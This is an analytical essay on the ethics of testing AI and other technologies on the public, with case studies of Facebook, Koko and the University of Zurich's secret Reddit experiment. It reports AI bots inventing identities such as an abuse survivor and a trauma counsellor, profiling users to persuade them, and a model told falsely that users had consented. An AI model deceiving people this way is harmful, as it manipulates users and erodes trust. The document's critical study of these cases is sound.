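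The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a simpler criterion in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its social benefits and risks. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was. A technology can also be experimental for some of its effects but not others. After fifty years, nuclear power was no longer experimental in some respects, but fifty years is very little experience with storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, a developer could argue that chatbots are no longer experimental as a tool for drafting letters, but it could not argue this about their effects on people who grow up with an artificial companion, because nobody has yet done so from infancy to adulthood.

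Linnet Taylor applied the idea to generative AI in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Software companies have long treated their products as permanently unfinished and watched users in real time, so they always have people to test on. Taylor's earlier examples include biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and mobile operators that offered their African customers to firms wanting to test new applications. Generative AI extends the practice to the general public, with no formal mechanism for considering the harms. Taylor wants regulators to broaden their definition of experimentation to include digital and data-driven testing, and to stop assuming that an experiment affects only one visible group.

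The harms in Taylor's essay include students cheating with ChatGPT and lawyers filing briefs with invented citations. These examples are good evidence that releases affect people who never chose to use the product, such as the lawyers' clients. They are weaker evidence that a release is an experiment, because probably no company released a chatbot to find out whether lawyers would check its citations.

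### Kroes's objection: nobody stands outside

The philosopher Peter Kroes argues in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2015) that introducing a technology with uncertain effects is not enough to make the introduction an experiment. He starts from what experiments in the natural and social sciences have in common. The experimenter chooses the system to study, keeps it the same throughout, and controls the conditions, for example by changing the pressure on a gas or by giving a treatment to one group and not to another. Nobody controls the outcome, since doing so would remove the reason to run the experiment. All this requires the experimenter to intervene in the system from outside it.

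Kroes accepts that real experiments fall short of this ideal. In an agricultural field trial, nobody controls the weather, but it is still clear what the researcher did to the crop and when.

A new technology often becomes part of what Kroes calls a socio-technical system, made up of equipment, people, organisations and rules. An electricity supply, for example, needs operators, billing, insurance and laws as well as cables and power stations. The people in the system act for their own reasons. Operators may go on strike, or depart from a protocol they think is wrong in a particular case. Groups also disagree about what the system is for, and therefore about what it includes, and they change parts of it to suit themselves. Everyone who could intervene is already part of the system, and none of them controls all of it.

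Controlling the parts of such a system may also not be enough to control the whole, as blackouts seem to show. This weakens a main reason for treating new technologies as experiments, which is that an experimenter can stop. Even when stopping is possible, it may not undo the changes already made. Sometimes an experiment also destroys the means of stopping it, as in the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster.

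Kroes considers whether a looser notion, the "design experiment", might fit better. In a design experiment, a term he takes from the political scientist Christopher Ansell, practitioners repeatedly change an intervention as they see how it works, without a sharp division between researchers and subjects. This is a fair description of how AI companies update their models. But Kroes doubts that a design experiment is really an experiment, because when the system keeps changing, it is unclear what anyone is learning about. If a company updated its chatbot three times in a year while its users became lonelier, it could not easily tell whether any version was responsible, or which one.

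The strength of the objection for AI depends partly on how a company distributes its model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can give a new version to a random tenth of its users, bring back the old version overnight or switch the service off. The owner of a dam has no comparable control. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, other people can copy and alter them, and the company cannot recall the copies. Even with a hosted chatbot, the company does not control how schools rewrite their exams or what other firms build on the model.

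Kroes concludes only that people should be cautious about applying moral principles such as informed consent to new technologies. His argument would not support the claim that developers owe the public nothing, because if nobody fully controls a release, the people it reaches may be in more danger than participants in a well-run trial. But lack of control limits which protections are possible. A developer can promise to watch for harm and to withdraw a hosted model, but not that withdrawing it will end the harm.

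### Hansson: experiments for knowledge and for results

A distinction in the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Experiments* (2015) undermines another defence a company might offer, that it was not experimenting because it wanted a better product rather than scientific knowledge. Hansson separates epistemic experiments, which are done to learn how the world works, from directly action-guiding ones, which test whether doing something brings about a result that people want. Colliding particles to observe how they interact is an epistemic experiment. A clinical trial of a painkiller is action-guiding, because the researchers are looking for pain relief and doctors might later use the same drug in ordinary care.

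A drug trial is an experiment even though the company running it wants a better product. An A/B test of two chatbot personalities has the same structure. The company checks which version produces more of an outcome it wants, such as longer conversations, and may then give that version to everyone.

A general release fits the definition of an experiment less well than an A/B test does. Hansson requires an experiment to aim at an outcome that is predictable in at least some respects, which usually means that someone could repeat the experiment. A company can repeat an A/B test on other users, but it cannot repeat the first release of a model into a society that is also changing for many other reasons. A release may also lack the purpose of an experiment. *Intervention and experiment*, an article on the philosophy of science, describes a received view that an experiment requires a deliberate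 intervention made to gain new knowledge. A company that released a model only to earn money would not meet that standard, even if it happened to learn something from the complaints.

Hansson gives an example of an official using the word "experiment" loosely. Israel's transport ministry raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres per hour in 1993, and to 110 in 1995. The director of the Road Safety Authority called this an experiment, but it had no study design, protocol or cut-off point for ending it early. Doctors asked for the kind of ethics review that medical experiments receive, but they were ignored. The higher speeds led to more deaths. This was not an experiment by Hansson's definition, but drivers would have been safer if the government had run a real one, with a rule for stopping when deaths rose. A strict definition is useful in the philosophy of science,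 but using it to decide which projects need ethics review can exempt the most careless ones.

### Van de Poel's reply and his sixteen conditions

Van de Poel's article, published nine months after Kroes's, does not mention it but contains a reply. Van de Poel agrees that a technology entering society has no single, scientifically trained experimenter. He calls its introduction a *de facto* experiment because unexpected effects are likely even after every reasonable effort to predict them. Society can leave that experiment unplanned or make it deliberate by introducing the technology gradually, monitoring the effects and using what it learns. On this view, society should build as much control as possible, and a lack of control is no reason to drop the comparison with experiments. *Editors’ Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016) describes a similar proposal by Viola Schiaffonati, who distinguishes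 control through anticipation from control that people exercise after a technology has entered society.

Van de Poel favours gradual introduction because of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know its effects. By the time they know the effects, it may be too entrenched to change.

Van de Poel drew up sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment, starting from the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule's approval criteria. He sorted their requirements under four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He then asked whether each requirement made sense for a new technology. If it did not, he looked for the moral concern behind it and, where that concern still applied, wrote a new condition.

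Seven of the conditions are about avoiding harm, and four of these have close medical counterparts. Developers should first use all other reasonable means of learning about the risks and benefits, such as laboratory and field tests. They should monitor the effects while respecting privacy, be able and willing to change or stop the experiment, and contain risks as far as reasonably possible. The containment condition is weaker than its medical counterpart. The Nuremberg Code prohibits experiments that researchers have reason to believe will cause death or disabling injury, but Van de Poel thinks developers usually cannot rule out particular harms when the risks are unknown.

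The remaining conditions on harm come from theorists of trial and error. Developers should scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible so that society does not become locked into one technology, and avoid experiments that undermine society's resilience, meaning its ability to cope with surprises. Medical codes have less need for such rules because hospitals do not normally reorganise themselves around a drug while it is still on trial, but they might do so around an AI system. A hospital that replaced its medical secretaries with one could not quickly go back if the system turned out to invent diagnoses.

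Under the principle of doing good, van de Poel requires only that it be reasonable to expect social benefits. The Common Rule and the Declaration ask reviewers to weigh risks against benefits, but he thinks this takes more knowledge than anyone has about a new technology. His condition is easy to satisfy because almost any AI company can name some likely benefit, even if well-informed outsiders expect the harm to be greater.

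Another condition is a clear division of responsibility for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, changing and stopping the experiment. It replaces the medical requirements for qualified researchers and a scientifically sound design, which assume that someone is in charge. The condition is van de Poel's most direct answer to Kroes's problem. Suppose a school uses a tutoring program that one firm has built on another firm's model. The school may notice that the tutor is misleading pupils, but it cannot change the underlying model, a limit Mollen points out for organisations that only pay for access. Someone has to decide beforehand who will watch for harm and who must correct it. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI and robots in warehouses and treats responsibility as a fifth principle.

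Van de Poel sets four conditions to protect autonomy. The people affected should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, and democratically legitimate bodies should approve it. This collective approval replaces individual consent, partly because developers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect. It also replaces approval by an ethics board. That is a major departure from medicine's institutions, since a typical ethics board has no democratic mandate. Withdrawal can be difficult. For example, Hosseini and colleagues note that employees may feel obliged to wear a tracking device that their employer calls voluntary.

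The last group of conditions concerns justice. The experiment should exclude vulnerable people, give them additional protection or particularly benefit them. Hazards and benefits should be fairly distributed, and harm should be reversible or, if that is impossible, compensated. The Declaration has more specific rules, such as comparing a new treatment with the best proven one and giving participants access to the new treatment after the trial. Van de Poel requires fairness in general terms because a technology can affect many more groups than a trial does, and can shift power between them. For example, a program that lets employers monitor staff more cheaply would shift power even if it injured nobody.

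Van de Poel marked the Declaration's duties to register studies and publish their results as not applicable, and left them out. That is hard to defend for AI, because a company could arguably meet all of his sixteen conditions and still keep secret what it had learned about harm to its users.

Martin Peterson, another philosopher of technology, has criticised the whole approach. In *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel takes Peterson's objection to be that the approach replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. Replacing that question does have a practical advantage, because a reviewer can check whether a developer has a way to notice harm and withdraw a new model, even if nobody can yet say whether the model is acceptable overall.

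The framework would still need work before a board could use it to make decisions. Van de Poel did not intend it as a checklist, and he allows stronger moral reasons to override any of the conditions, so it is unclear whether a single failure, such as having no means of stopping the experiment, should block a release. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, nobody has formally tested the social-experiment approach, at least in an institution, whereas from 1972 to 1995 the United States formally assessed technologies before their introduction.

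### Research and practice in American law

American law has a narrower test. Under the Common Rule, a systematic investigation counts as research only if it is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

A company that only reads complaints as they arrive is not investigating systematically. The definition says "designed", so a release depends on its plan to count as research and does not become research because someone later notices an interesting pattern in the logs. A planned study of those logs could itself be research.

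Companies' best argument that their tests are not research rests on the requirement of generalizable knowledge. The finding that one version of an app keeps users longer than another may be of no use outside that app, but a test designed to find out whether people confide more in a chatbot that remembers their names concerns human behaviour in general. Many tests could fit either description. The definition of research does not mention publication, so keeping the results secret does not by itself exempt a study.

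The Belmont Report, which set out the principles behind the Rule, separated research from practice. Practice means interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis and aims to contribute to generalizable knowledge, usually under a formal protocol. The report added that a procedure is not research merely because it is new or untested, although radically new procedures should be formally studied at an early stage. Releasing an AI model would therefore not count as research merely because the model is new.

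But a general release is not practice in this sense either, because the company does not act solely for the good of an individual client, as a doctor is supposed to. The commission was mainly separating practice from research in the work of doctors and behavioural scientists, and its distinction does not obviously cover a firm that tries out a product on millions of strangers for profit.

Hansson uses the term "boundary problem" for the question of why research should face stricter rules than similar activities. Mollen's dissertation examines a related inconsistency, that university studies need ethics review while companies and public bodies often test technology on people without it. Mollen considers four possible justifications: the risk, the setting, the goal and the researcher's professional role. Mollen finds none convincing, but says the point about professional roles is not fully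 settled. Universities and companies both run harmless tests and dangerous ones, and both may do so in public places or for commercial reasons. This is a strong argument for reviewing risky A/B tests, but a weaker one for reviewing a general release, because Mollen compares different kinds of research and a release may not be research.

The legal definition can also favour companies that do not study their models' effects. A company that plans a careful study of how its new model affects people comes closer to doing research than one that releases the same model and measures nothing. This is one reason critics say ethics review penalises learning.

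### Four activities under four tests

The table compares four cases: a randomised trial of a chatbot for depression, an A/B test of two chatbot personalities, a general release of a new model, and an internal test of whether a model can break into a simulated network. The questions about control and repeatability come from Kroes and Hansson, and the question about unknown social effects comes from van de Poel. The last column applies the Common Rule's definitions but does not address whether the Rule binds the company.

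| Activity | Does someone control it from outside? | Is it a repeatable test of an intervention? | Does it introduce unknown effects into society? | Is it research with human subjects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Yes, researchers assign the treatment and keep it constant | Yes, and it is action-guiding | On a small scale, as a way to learn before wider use | Yes |
| A/B test | Largely, since the company decides who gets which version | Yes, and it is action-guiding | Yes, if the change is new enough to have unknown effects | Only if the company designed it to produce generalizable knowledge |
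| General release | No, although the company may be able to withdraw the model | Usually not | Yes | Usually not, although a planned study of the release could be |
| Internal safety test | Yes, as long as the model stays inside the simulation | Yes, and it is usually epistemic | Not unless the model gets out | Often research, but without human subjects |

The internal test is usually epistemic because the developer wants to know what the model can do and does not want it to break into anyone's network. If the model escaped and damaged a stranger's computer, the owner would be a bystander but probably not a human subject, even if they suffered the worst harm in the study, because the developer was not collecting information about people.

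Definitions of an experiment differ most on general release, which also reaches the most people. Under the stricter definitions, a general release is usually not an experiment because it lacks a comparison group or a fixed treatment. But the reason to monitor a release, limit its scale and be ready to stop it is that it exposes people to unknown harm, which is true whether or not it is an experiment. Duties to follow a fixed protocol or report the result of a comparison make sense only if the company is conducting a study.

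A company can run an experiment within a release. If it gives a new model to a random 5% of its users and compares them with the rest before expanding the release, that comparison is an A/B test. The company can describe the test to a reviewer beforehand and report the results afterwards.

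## What happened when people were tested online without being told?

Facebook, a peer-support service called Koko and a team at the University of Zurich each ran an experiment on people online who knew little or nothing about it. No ethics board reviewed Facebook's experiment before it ran, and apparently none reviewed Koko's. An ethics committee reviewed the Zurich study, but its advice was not binding and the researchers did not follow it.

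### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, published in PNAS. The experiment tested whether people pick up emotions from text alone. It also tested whether emotional posts were more engaging, a question about Facebook's own product.

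Anyone who used Facebook in English was eligible for the experiment. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. For one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed each time the user loaded it. Another group lost negative posts in the same way, and two control groups lost posts at random. The missing posts stayed visible on friends' own pages, and the experiment did not affect direct messages.

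The effects were very small. In their own posts, people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per 10,000. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per 10,000. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, far smaller than the ordinary differences between people, and Facebook could detect it only because each group had about 155,000 members. These small averages don't prove that the experiment hurt nobody, because a few people could have taken the change badly, and counting words is a crude way to measure mood.

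Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they created their accounts. Accepting such a policy does not meet the standard for informed consent in the Common Rule or the Declaration of Helsinki, because a general policy cannot describe the purpose and risks of an experiment that nobody has planned yet.

Jeffrey Hancock was at Cornell University at the time of the study, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student. Cornell's ethics board decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, told Retraction Watch that the data presumably already existed when the researchers applied to the board. Boards often scrutinise the analysis of existing data less than a new experiment. However, the paper credits all three authors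 with designing the research. If Hancock and Guillory helped plan the manipulation, Cornell could have reviewed it before anyone's feed changed.

The journal's own safeguard was also weak. PNAS required authors to follow the Common Rule, but its editors relied on what the authors told them when they accepted the paper. After the public outcry, editor-in-chief Verma explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Rule when it collected the data. Verma was still concerned that the data collection "may have involved" departures from the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

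*Emotional Contagion*, a chapter in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, says the study was criticized mainly because participants had not consented to anything beyond the terms of service and because there was no meaningful outside review. On consent, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that a review board could have approved the study and waived the requirement. The Common Rule allows a waiver if a study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and does not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform participants afterwards.

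The Facebook study arguably met these conditions. Facebook's algorithm already decided which posts people saw, so a week of slightly different filtering resembled an ordinary week on the site. Telling people that the feed was hiding their friends' happy posts would probably have changed what they wrote.

The weak point is the risk, because a board has to judge it before the results are in. Kramer and colleagues cited earlier research suggesting that depression can spread through social networks. A careful board would have asked how losing up to 90% of the positive posts in a feed might affect someone who was already depressed. It might still have approved the study, perhaps with a lower limit on how many posts Facebook could hide. It could also have required Facebook to notify the participants afterwards, which would have been easy to do in the News Feed.

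Other defenders pointed to the quality of the research or to how the rules treat publication. The sociologist Dingwall (2014) noted in *On the Ethics of Facebook* that other researchers had broadly accepted the design and methods as robust. Robust methods satisfy one of a board's criteria but do not settle the question of consent. An article on the medical site KevinMD (2014) observed that Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that attracted the most clicks, and that nobody would have objected if Facebook had manipulated emotions purely for internal purposes. Facebook attracted criticism because it tried to answer a general scientific question and published the answer.

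But the users' feeds would have been the same if Facebook had kept the results secret, so the argument supports reviewing risky internal tests as well.

Some people who worked with ethics boards took a stricter view. One told Relias Media's *Special Report* that they did not want to be involved with unethically collected data. A university that took this view would ask how a company obtained its data before letting staff analyse it. That rule would have applied to the Facebook study, but only after the experiment was over. To step in earlier, a university would have to require review as soon as its researchers help to design a company's experiment. Facebook later set up an internal review process.

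### Koko's AI-assisted support messages

On Koko, a nonprofit service, people describe a personal problem and other users reply with support. On 6 January 2023, its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. The people replying could ask "Koko Bot" for a draft and then edit, send or reject it, according to Gizmodo. The test covered about 30,000 messages, and Koko ended it after a few days.

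Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. This is weak evidence that the AI helped anyone. The helpers decided when to use a draft and could discard bad ones, so the two sets of messages were not comparable. A high rating also does not show that the recipient felt better a week later.

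Reports differ about how much the recipients knew. Morris told Gizmodo Australia that Koko explained the bot when people signed up. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that recipients saw a notification that someone had replied to their post, labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", with no further details of the bot's role. But Morris had written in a Twitter thread, quoted in New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". This suggests that many recipients had not understood the label. If so, the notice did not meet the Belmont Report's requirement of comprehension. The label also did not tell people that they were in a test or let them ask for a reply without AI.

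Morris said the study was exempt from informed consent law. Canadian Healthcare Technology reported that he cited earlier published research by the company that had also been exempt, and noted that everyone must consent to use the service. He also pointed out that the data were anonymous.

An ethics board would probably not have accepted these grounds. An exemption for one study does not cover another with a different intervention. Anonymity can help to exempt the analysis of existing records, but Koko was changing the messages that distressed people received. The Common Rule's exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" would not clearly fit either, because a clumsy reply to someone in crisis might do harm. But Koko needed no exemption from the Rule if it ran the test without federal money. A few state laws, such as Maryland's, also cover research without federal funding.

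Morris's best defence was that a person checked every message. He told reporters that Koko was not pairing people with GPT-3 but helping its volunteers write better replies faster. Human checking makes a dangerous message less likely, but the helpers were other users of the service, and one reading quickly may approve a draft that a trained clinician would have stopped. The psychiatrist John Torous objected that people seeking mental health support are especially vulnerable and that Koko had not properly disclosed the nature of the experiment to them. The medical ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, thought the test would set back the use of AI in mental health by offending practitioners and potential users.

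The person running Koko's test decided that it didn't need review, and none took place. A rule requiring someone independent to confirm any exemption would probably have caught the problem, because the reviewer would have read the notification and seen how little it explained. Koko could easily have asked for consent by offering each person a choice between a reply written with AI and one written without. Some people might have rated the AI-assisted messages lower once they knew, but Koko needed to learn that anyway, since an honest service would have to tell its users about the AI after the test.

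The only known penalty was bad publicity. Morris's thread received more than eight million views, and he told Gizmodo that he "shouldn't have tried discussing it on Twitter". Another company could easily conclude that it should run the same test and keep quiet about it.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI models to write comments under the names of invented users on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Most Reddit forums are run by volunteer moderators, and this one bans undisclosed AI content.

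The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For personalised replies, a model read the original poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The system then generated 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes. The researchers wrote that one of them had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

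| Kind of reply | What the AI had to work with | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% |
| Personalised | The post and the guessed personal details | 18% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Human comparison | Not applicable | 3% |

The draft concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but the comparison has problems. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped any that were later deleted by the people who wrote them, which left only 478. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, an article in Pursuit, also criticised the lack of controls for other bots and trolls. The difference between generic and personalised replies was well within the margin of error, so the experiment gave no clear evidence that profiling people made the AI more persuasive. Profiling was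 one of the most intrusive parts of the study and taught the researchers little, though they could not have known that in advance.

In many of the comments, the bots invented identities or personal experiences. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One bot wrote in detail about being abused at 15. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. They used a language model to label the text and checked samples by hand. The bots claimed an identity or experience of their own in 42.9% of the comments and referred to identities on the other side of the argument in 46.1%. The second figure probably overstates how often the bots singled out the person they were answering, because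 the labelled examples include general remarks about groups such as teenagers.

The researchers also told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, though none had, and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quoted these instructions. An ethics board that asked to see them would have noticed the false claim immediately.

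### What the Zurich committee advised

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024. The project was one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion and, according to Swissinfo, the only one that involved bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

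In their draft, the researchers wrote that the committee had approved the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number. But *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that, according to a university spokesperson, the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, and researchers are responsible for their own projects. A board under the Common Rule could have blocked the study. If the committee's advice to follow the forum's rules had been binding, the researchers would have had to disclose the bots, and the experiment could not have gone ahead in this form.

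According to the moderators, the committee had considered "values based arguments", but the researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it. The researchers had also mentioned a provision that let them submit a group of studies together before settling the details of each. A protocol that leaves the details open is hard to enforce because it is unclear what counts as a change. Properly enforcing the rule against unapproved amendments would have brought the profiling before the committee.

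The Zurich committee identified the main problems a year before the public heard of them, but its review was ineffective. The power to refuse the study would have helped more than additional expertise.

A stronger committee might still not have foreseen the false identities. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission, said she would have checked that the study carried only the risks of daily life, had no workable alternative and promised enough knowledge to justify proceeding without consent. Researchers should also tell participants about such a study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils. But she admitted that she might not have predicted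 that a bot would pose as a trauma therapist, which she thought probably meant the study was no longer low-risk. A committee could have reduced this uncertainty by reading a few hundred trial replies before the bots posted any.

### The dispute over harm and secrecy

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before informing the members on 26 April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that they also permanently stopped using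 the data.

The researchers argued that secrecy was necessary because studies with consent cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, as they would be if a malicious group used the same technology (quoted in Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They also considered the intrusion small. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks, and the remaining 13 wrote about 10 to 15 posts a day on a forum that receives around 7,000. Members of r/changemyview had also asked for people to argue with them.

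That last point fairly answers objections to the attempt to change people's minds, but not the complaint that members thought they were hearing from a real survivor of abuse. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, described a wider harm in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum works only if its members trust each other, and they may no longer believe they are talking to people. The bots' share of daily posts doesn't measure this damage, since a member who has read about the experiment may suspect any stranger of being a bot.

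*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, called the study unethical but added that companies are probably running many more such experiments with even less oversight. The coalition did not say how many, and outsiders cannot reliably count them unless companies have to disclose them. The coalition asked regulators to support transparency for experiments on the public, whoever runs them.

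Three persuasion studies from 2026 help test the claim that secrecy was necessary. In one of them, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants held text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. All of them had given informed consent, and an Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute had approved the research. Researchers can therefore tell participants that they are in a study while concealing whether their partner is an AI.

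*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) carried a more obvious danger because the AI deliberately argued for claims that might be false. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ethics board ruled the study exempt, but the researchers still obtained consent, warned participants that the information might be inaccurate and did not conceal the AI. Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy received a corrective debriefing before leaving. They were better protected than the Reddit users, even though a committee had called the Reddit study exceptionally challenging.

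Participants in both studies still knew they were taking part in research, so the Zurich team could reply that neither shows how people behave in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36, or about 21 points, for the single open conversation.

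Kalla's result supports the Zurich team's view that artificial settings can mislead, since he concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger. But he used a chatbot built for the study and did not pose as abuse survivors in someone else's forum. His findings may not carry over to r/changemyview, where people invite disagreement, so what they encounter is closer to open persuasion.

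The moderators of r/changemyview said they would have refused permission for the Zurich experiment, although they had cooperated with other researchers who approached them first. The Zurich team could have looked for a willing forum, or started one whose members agreed that some accounts would be AI and that they wouldn't be told which. Recruiting enough people would have taken longer, and those people might have argued more warily than the members of r/changemyview did.

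## Does the law already require ethics review of AI tests on users?

As of late 2026, neither American federal law nor European Union law requires an ethics board to approve most of the tests that AI companies run on their users. The main exceptions are tests that use federal research money and tests of AI meant for medical use. Maryland has a broader law, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to online companies. The EU's AI Act requires a regulator's approval before some tests, but only for certain kinds of AI system.

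### The gap in American federal law

The Common Rule usually does not apply to A/B tests that a company funds itself, and many of those tests would not meet the Rule's definition of research even if they were federally funded.

According to the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for ethics boards, work to improve an organisation's own processes usually does not count as research, although it may if the organisation plans to apply the lessons more broadly. This distinction makes more sense for a hospital trying to reduce missed appointments than for a company whose product has hundreds of millions of users, because a lesson the company applies only to its own product can still affect more people than any clinical trial.

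*Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* (2018), a book chapter, uses the wider term "learning activities" for the ways companies study people, because only some of these activities meet the traditional definition of research. A law that covered all learning activities would avoid arguments about whether a result is generalizable. But it would also cover an online shop that counts clicks on a button, so it would need some test of risk.

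Medical law applies to private companies because it depends on what a product is for. The MRCT Center guide tells review boards to ask whether an AI system will eventually be used to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. If so, the study may need an investigational device exemption, which allows researchers to try an unapproved device on people. The FDA then requires ethics review regardless of who funds the study.

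The manufacturer usually specifies a product's intended use, so a company could probably avoid ethics review by marketing its depression chatbot as a friendly companion, even though depressed people would probably still use it.

### Maryland's statute and the Facebook study

In 2002, Maryland passed House Bill 917, which requires anyone who conducts research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal rules, known as the Common Rule, even if the research has no federal funding. The legislature borrowed the Common Rule's procedures, so it did not have to invent new ones.

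In 2014 James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, argued that this law applied to Facebook's emotional contagion study and to experiments by the dating site OkCupid. OkCupid had deliberately misinformed some users about how compatible they were with potential dates. It had also taken down photos for a day to see how people would react, and its chief executive described the tests in a blog post called "We Experiment on Human Beings!", according to UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*. MediaPost reported that the professors sent Maryland's attorney general a ten-page letter accusing both companies of "blatant violation of Maryland law". They read the statute as requiring the companies to describe the experiments to users, disclose the risks and let people opt out.

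Both companies changed what people saw in order to test their reactions, which is an intervention in the Common Rule's sense. Facebook then published its result as a general finding about human emotion. If Maryland applies the Rule to privately funded research, and the research reached people in Maryland, the study needed a board's approval and the users' informed consent, unless the board waived consent. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, also argued from consistency, since university researchers who ran similar experiments would typically have needed both.

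Facebook's privacy lawyer, Edward Palmieri, replied that the Maryland law did not apply to the company's research. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* describes how Grimmelmann treated Palmieri's use of the word "research" as an admission. Techdirt, a technology site, sided with Facebook and argued that Grimmelmann had stretched the statute to cover practically any company that studies its users to improve its service, a result it called "incompatible with basic common sense".

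The reply is fairly strong for ordinary product tests, many of which would not meet the Common Rule's definition of research, however a lawyer describes them in a letter. It is weaker for the Facebook study, which was designed to answer a general question about whether emotions spread through text. Review would also have been less burdensome than the objection suggests, since the Rule exempts some low-risk research and allows boards to waive consent in other cases.

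A harder problem for the professors is where online research takes place. If a company in California alters the feeds of people in Maryland, a court could decide that the research took place in either state, and a letter to an attorney general does not settle the question. Even if the professors were right, a company could avoid the law by excluding Maryland residents from its experiments, which would not protect people in other states.

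### The DETOUR bill

A national rule would close that loophole, and US senators from both parties have proposed one. The *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (DETOUR Act) would have applied to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period. Its 2023 version covered behavioural or psychological experiments with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users".

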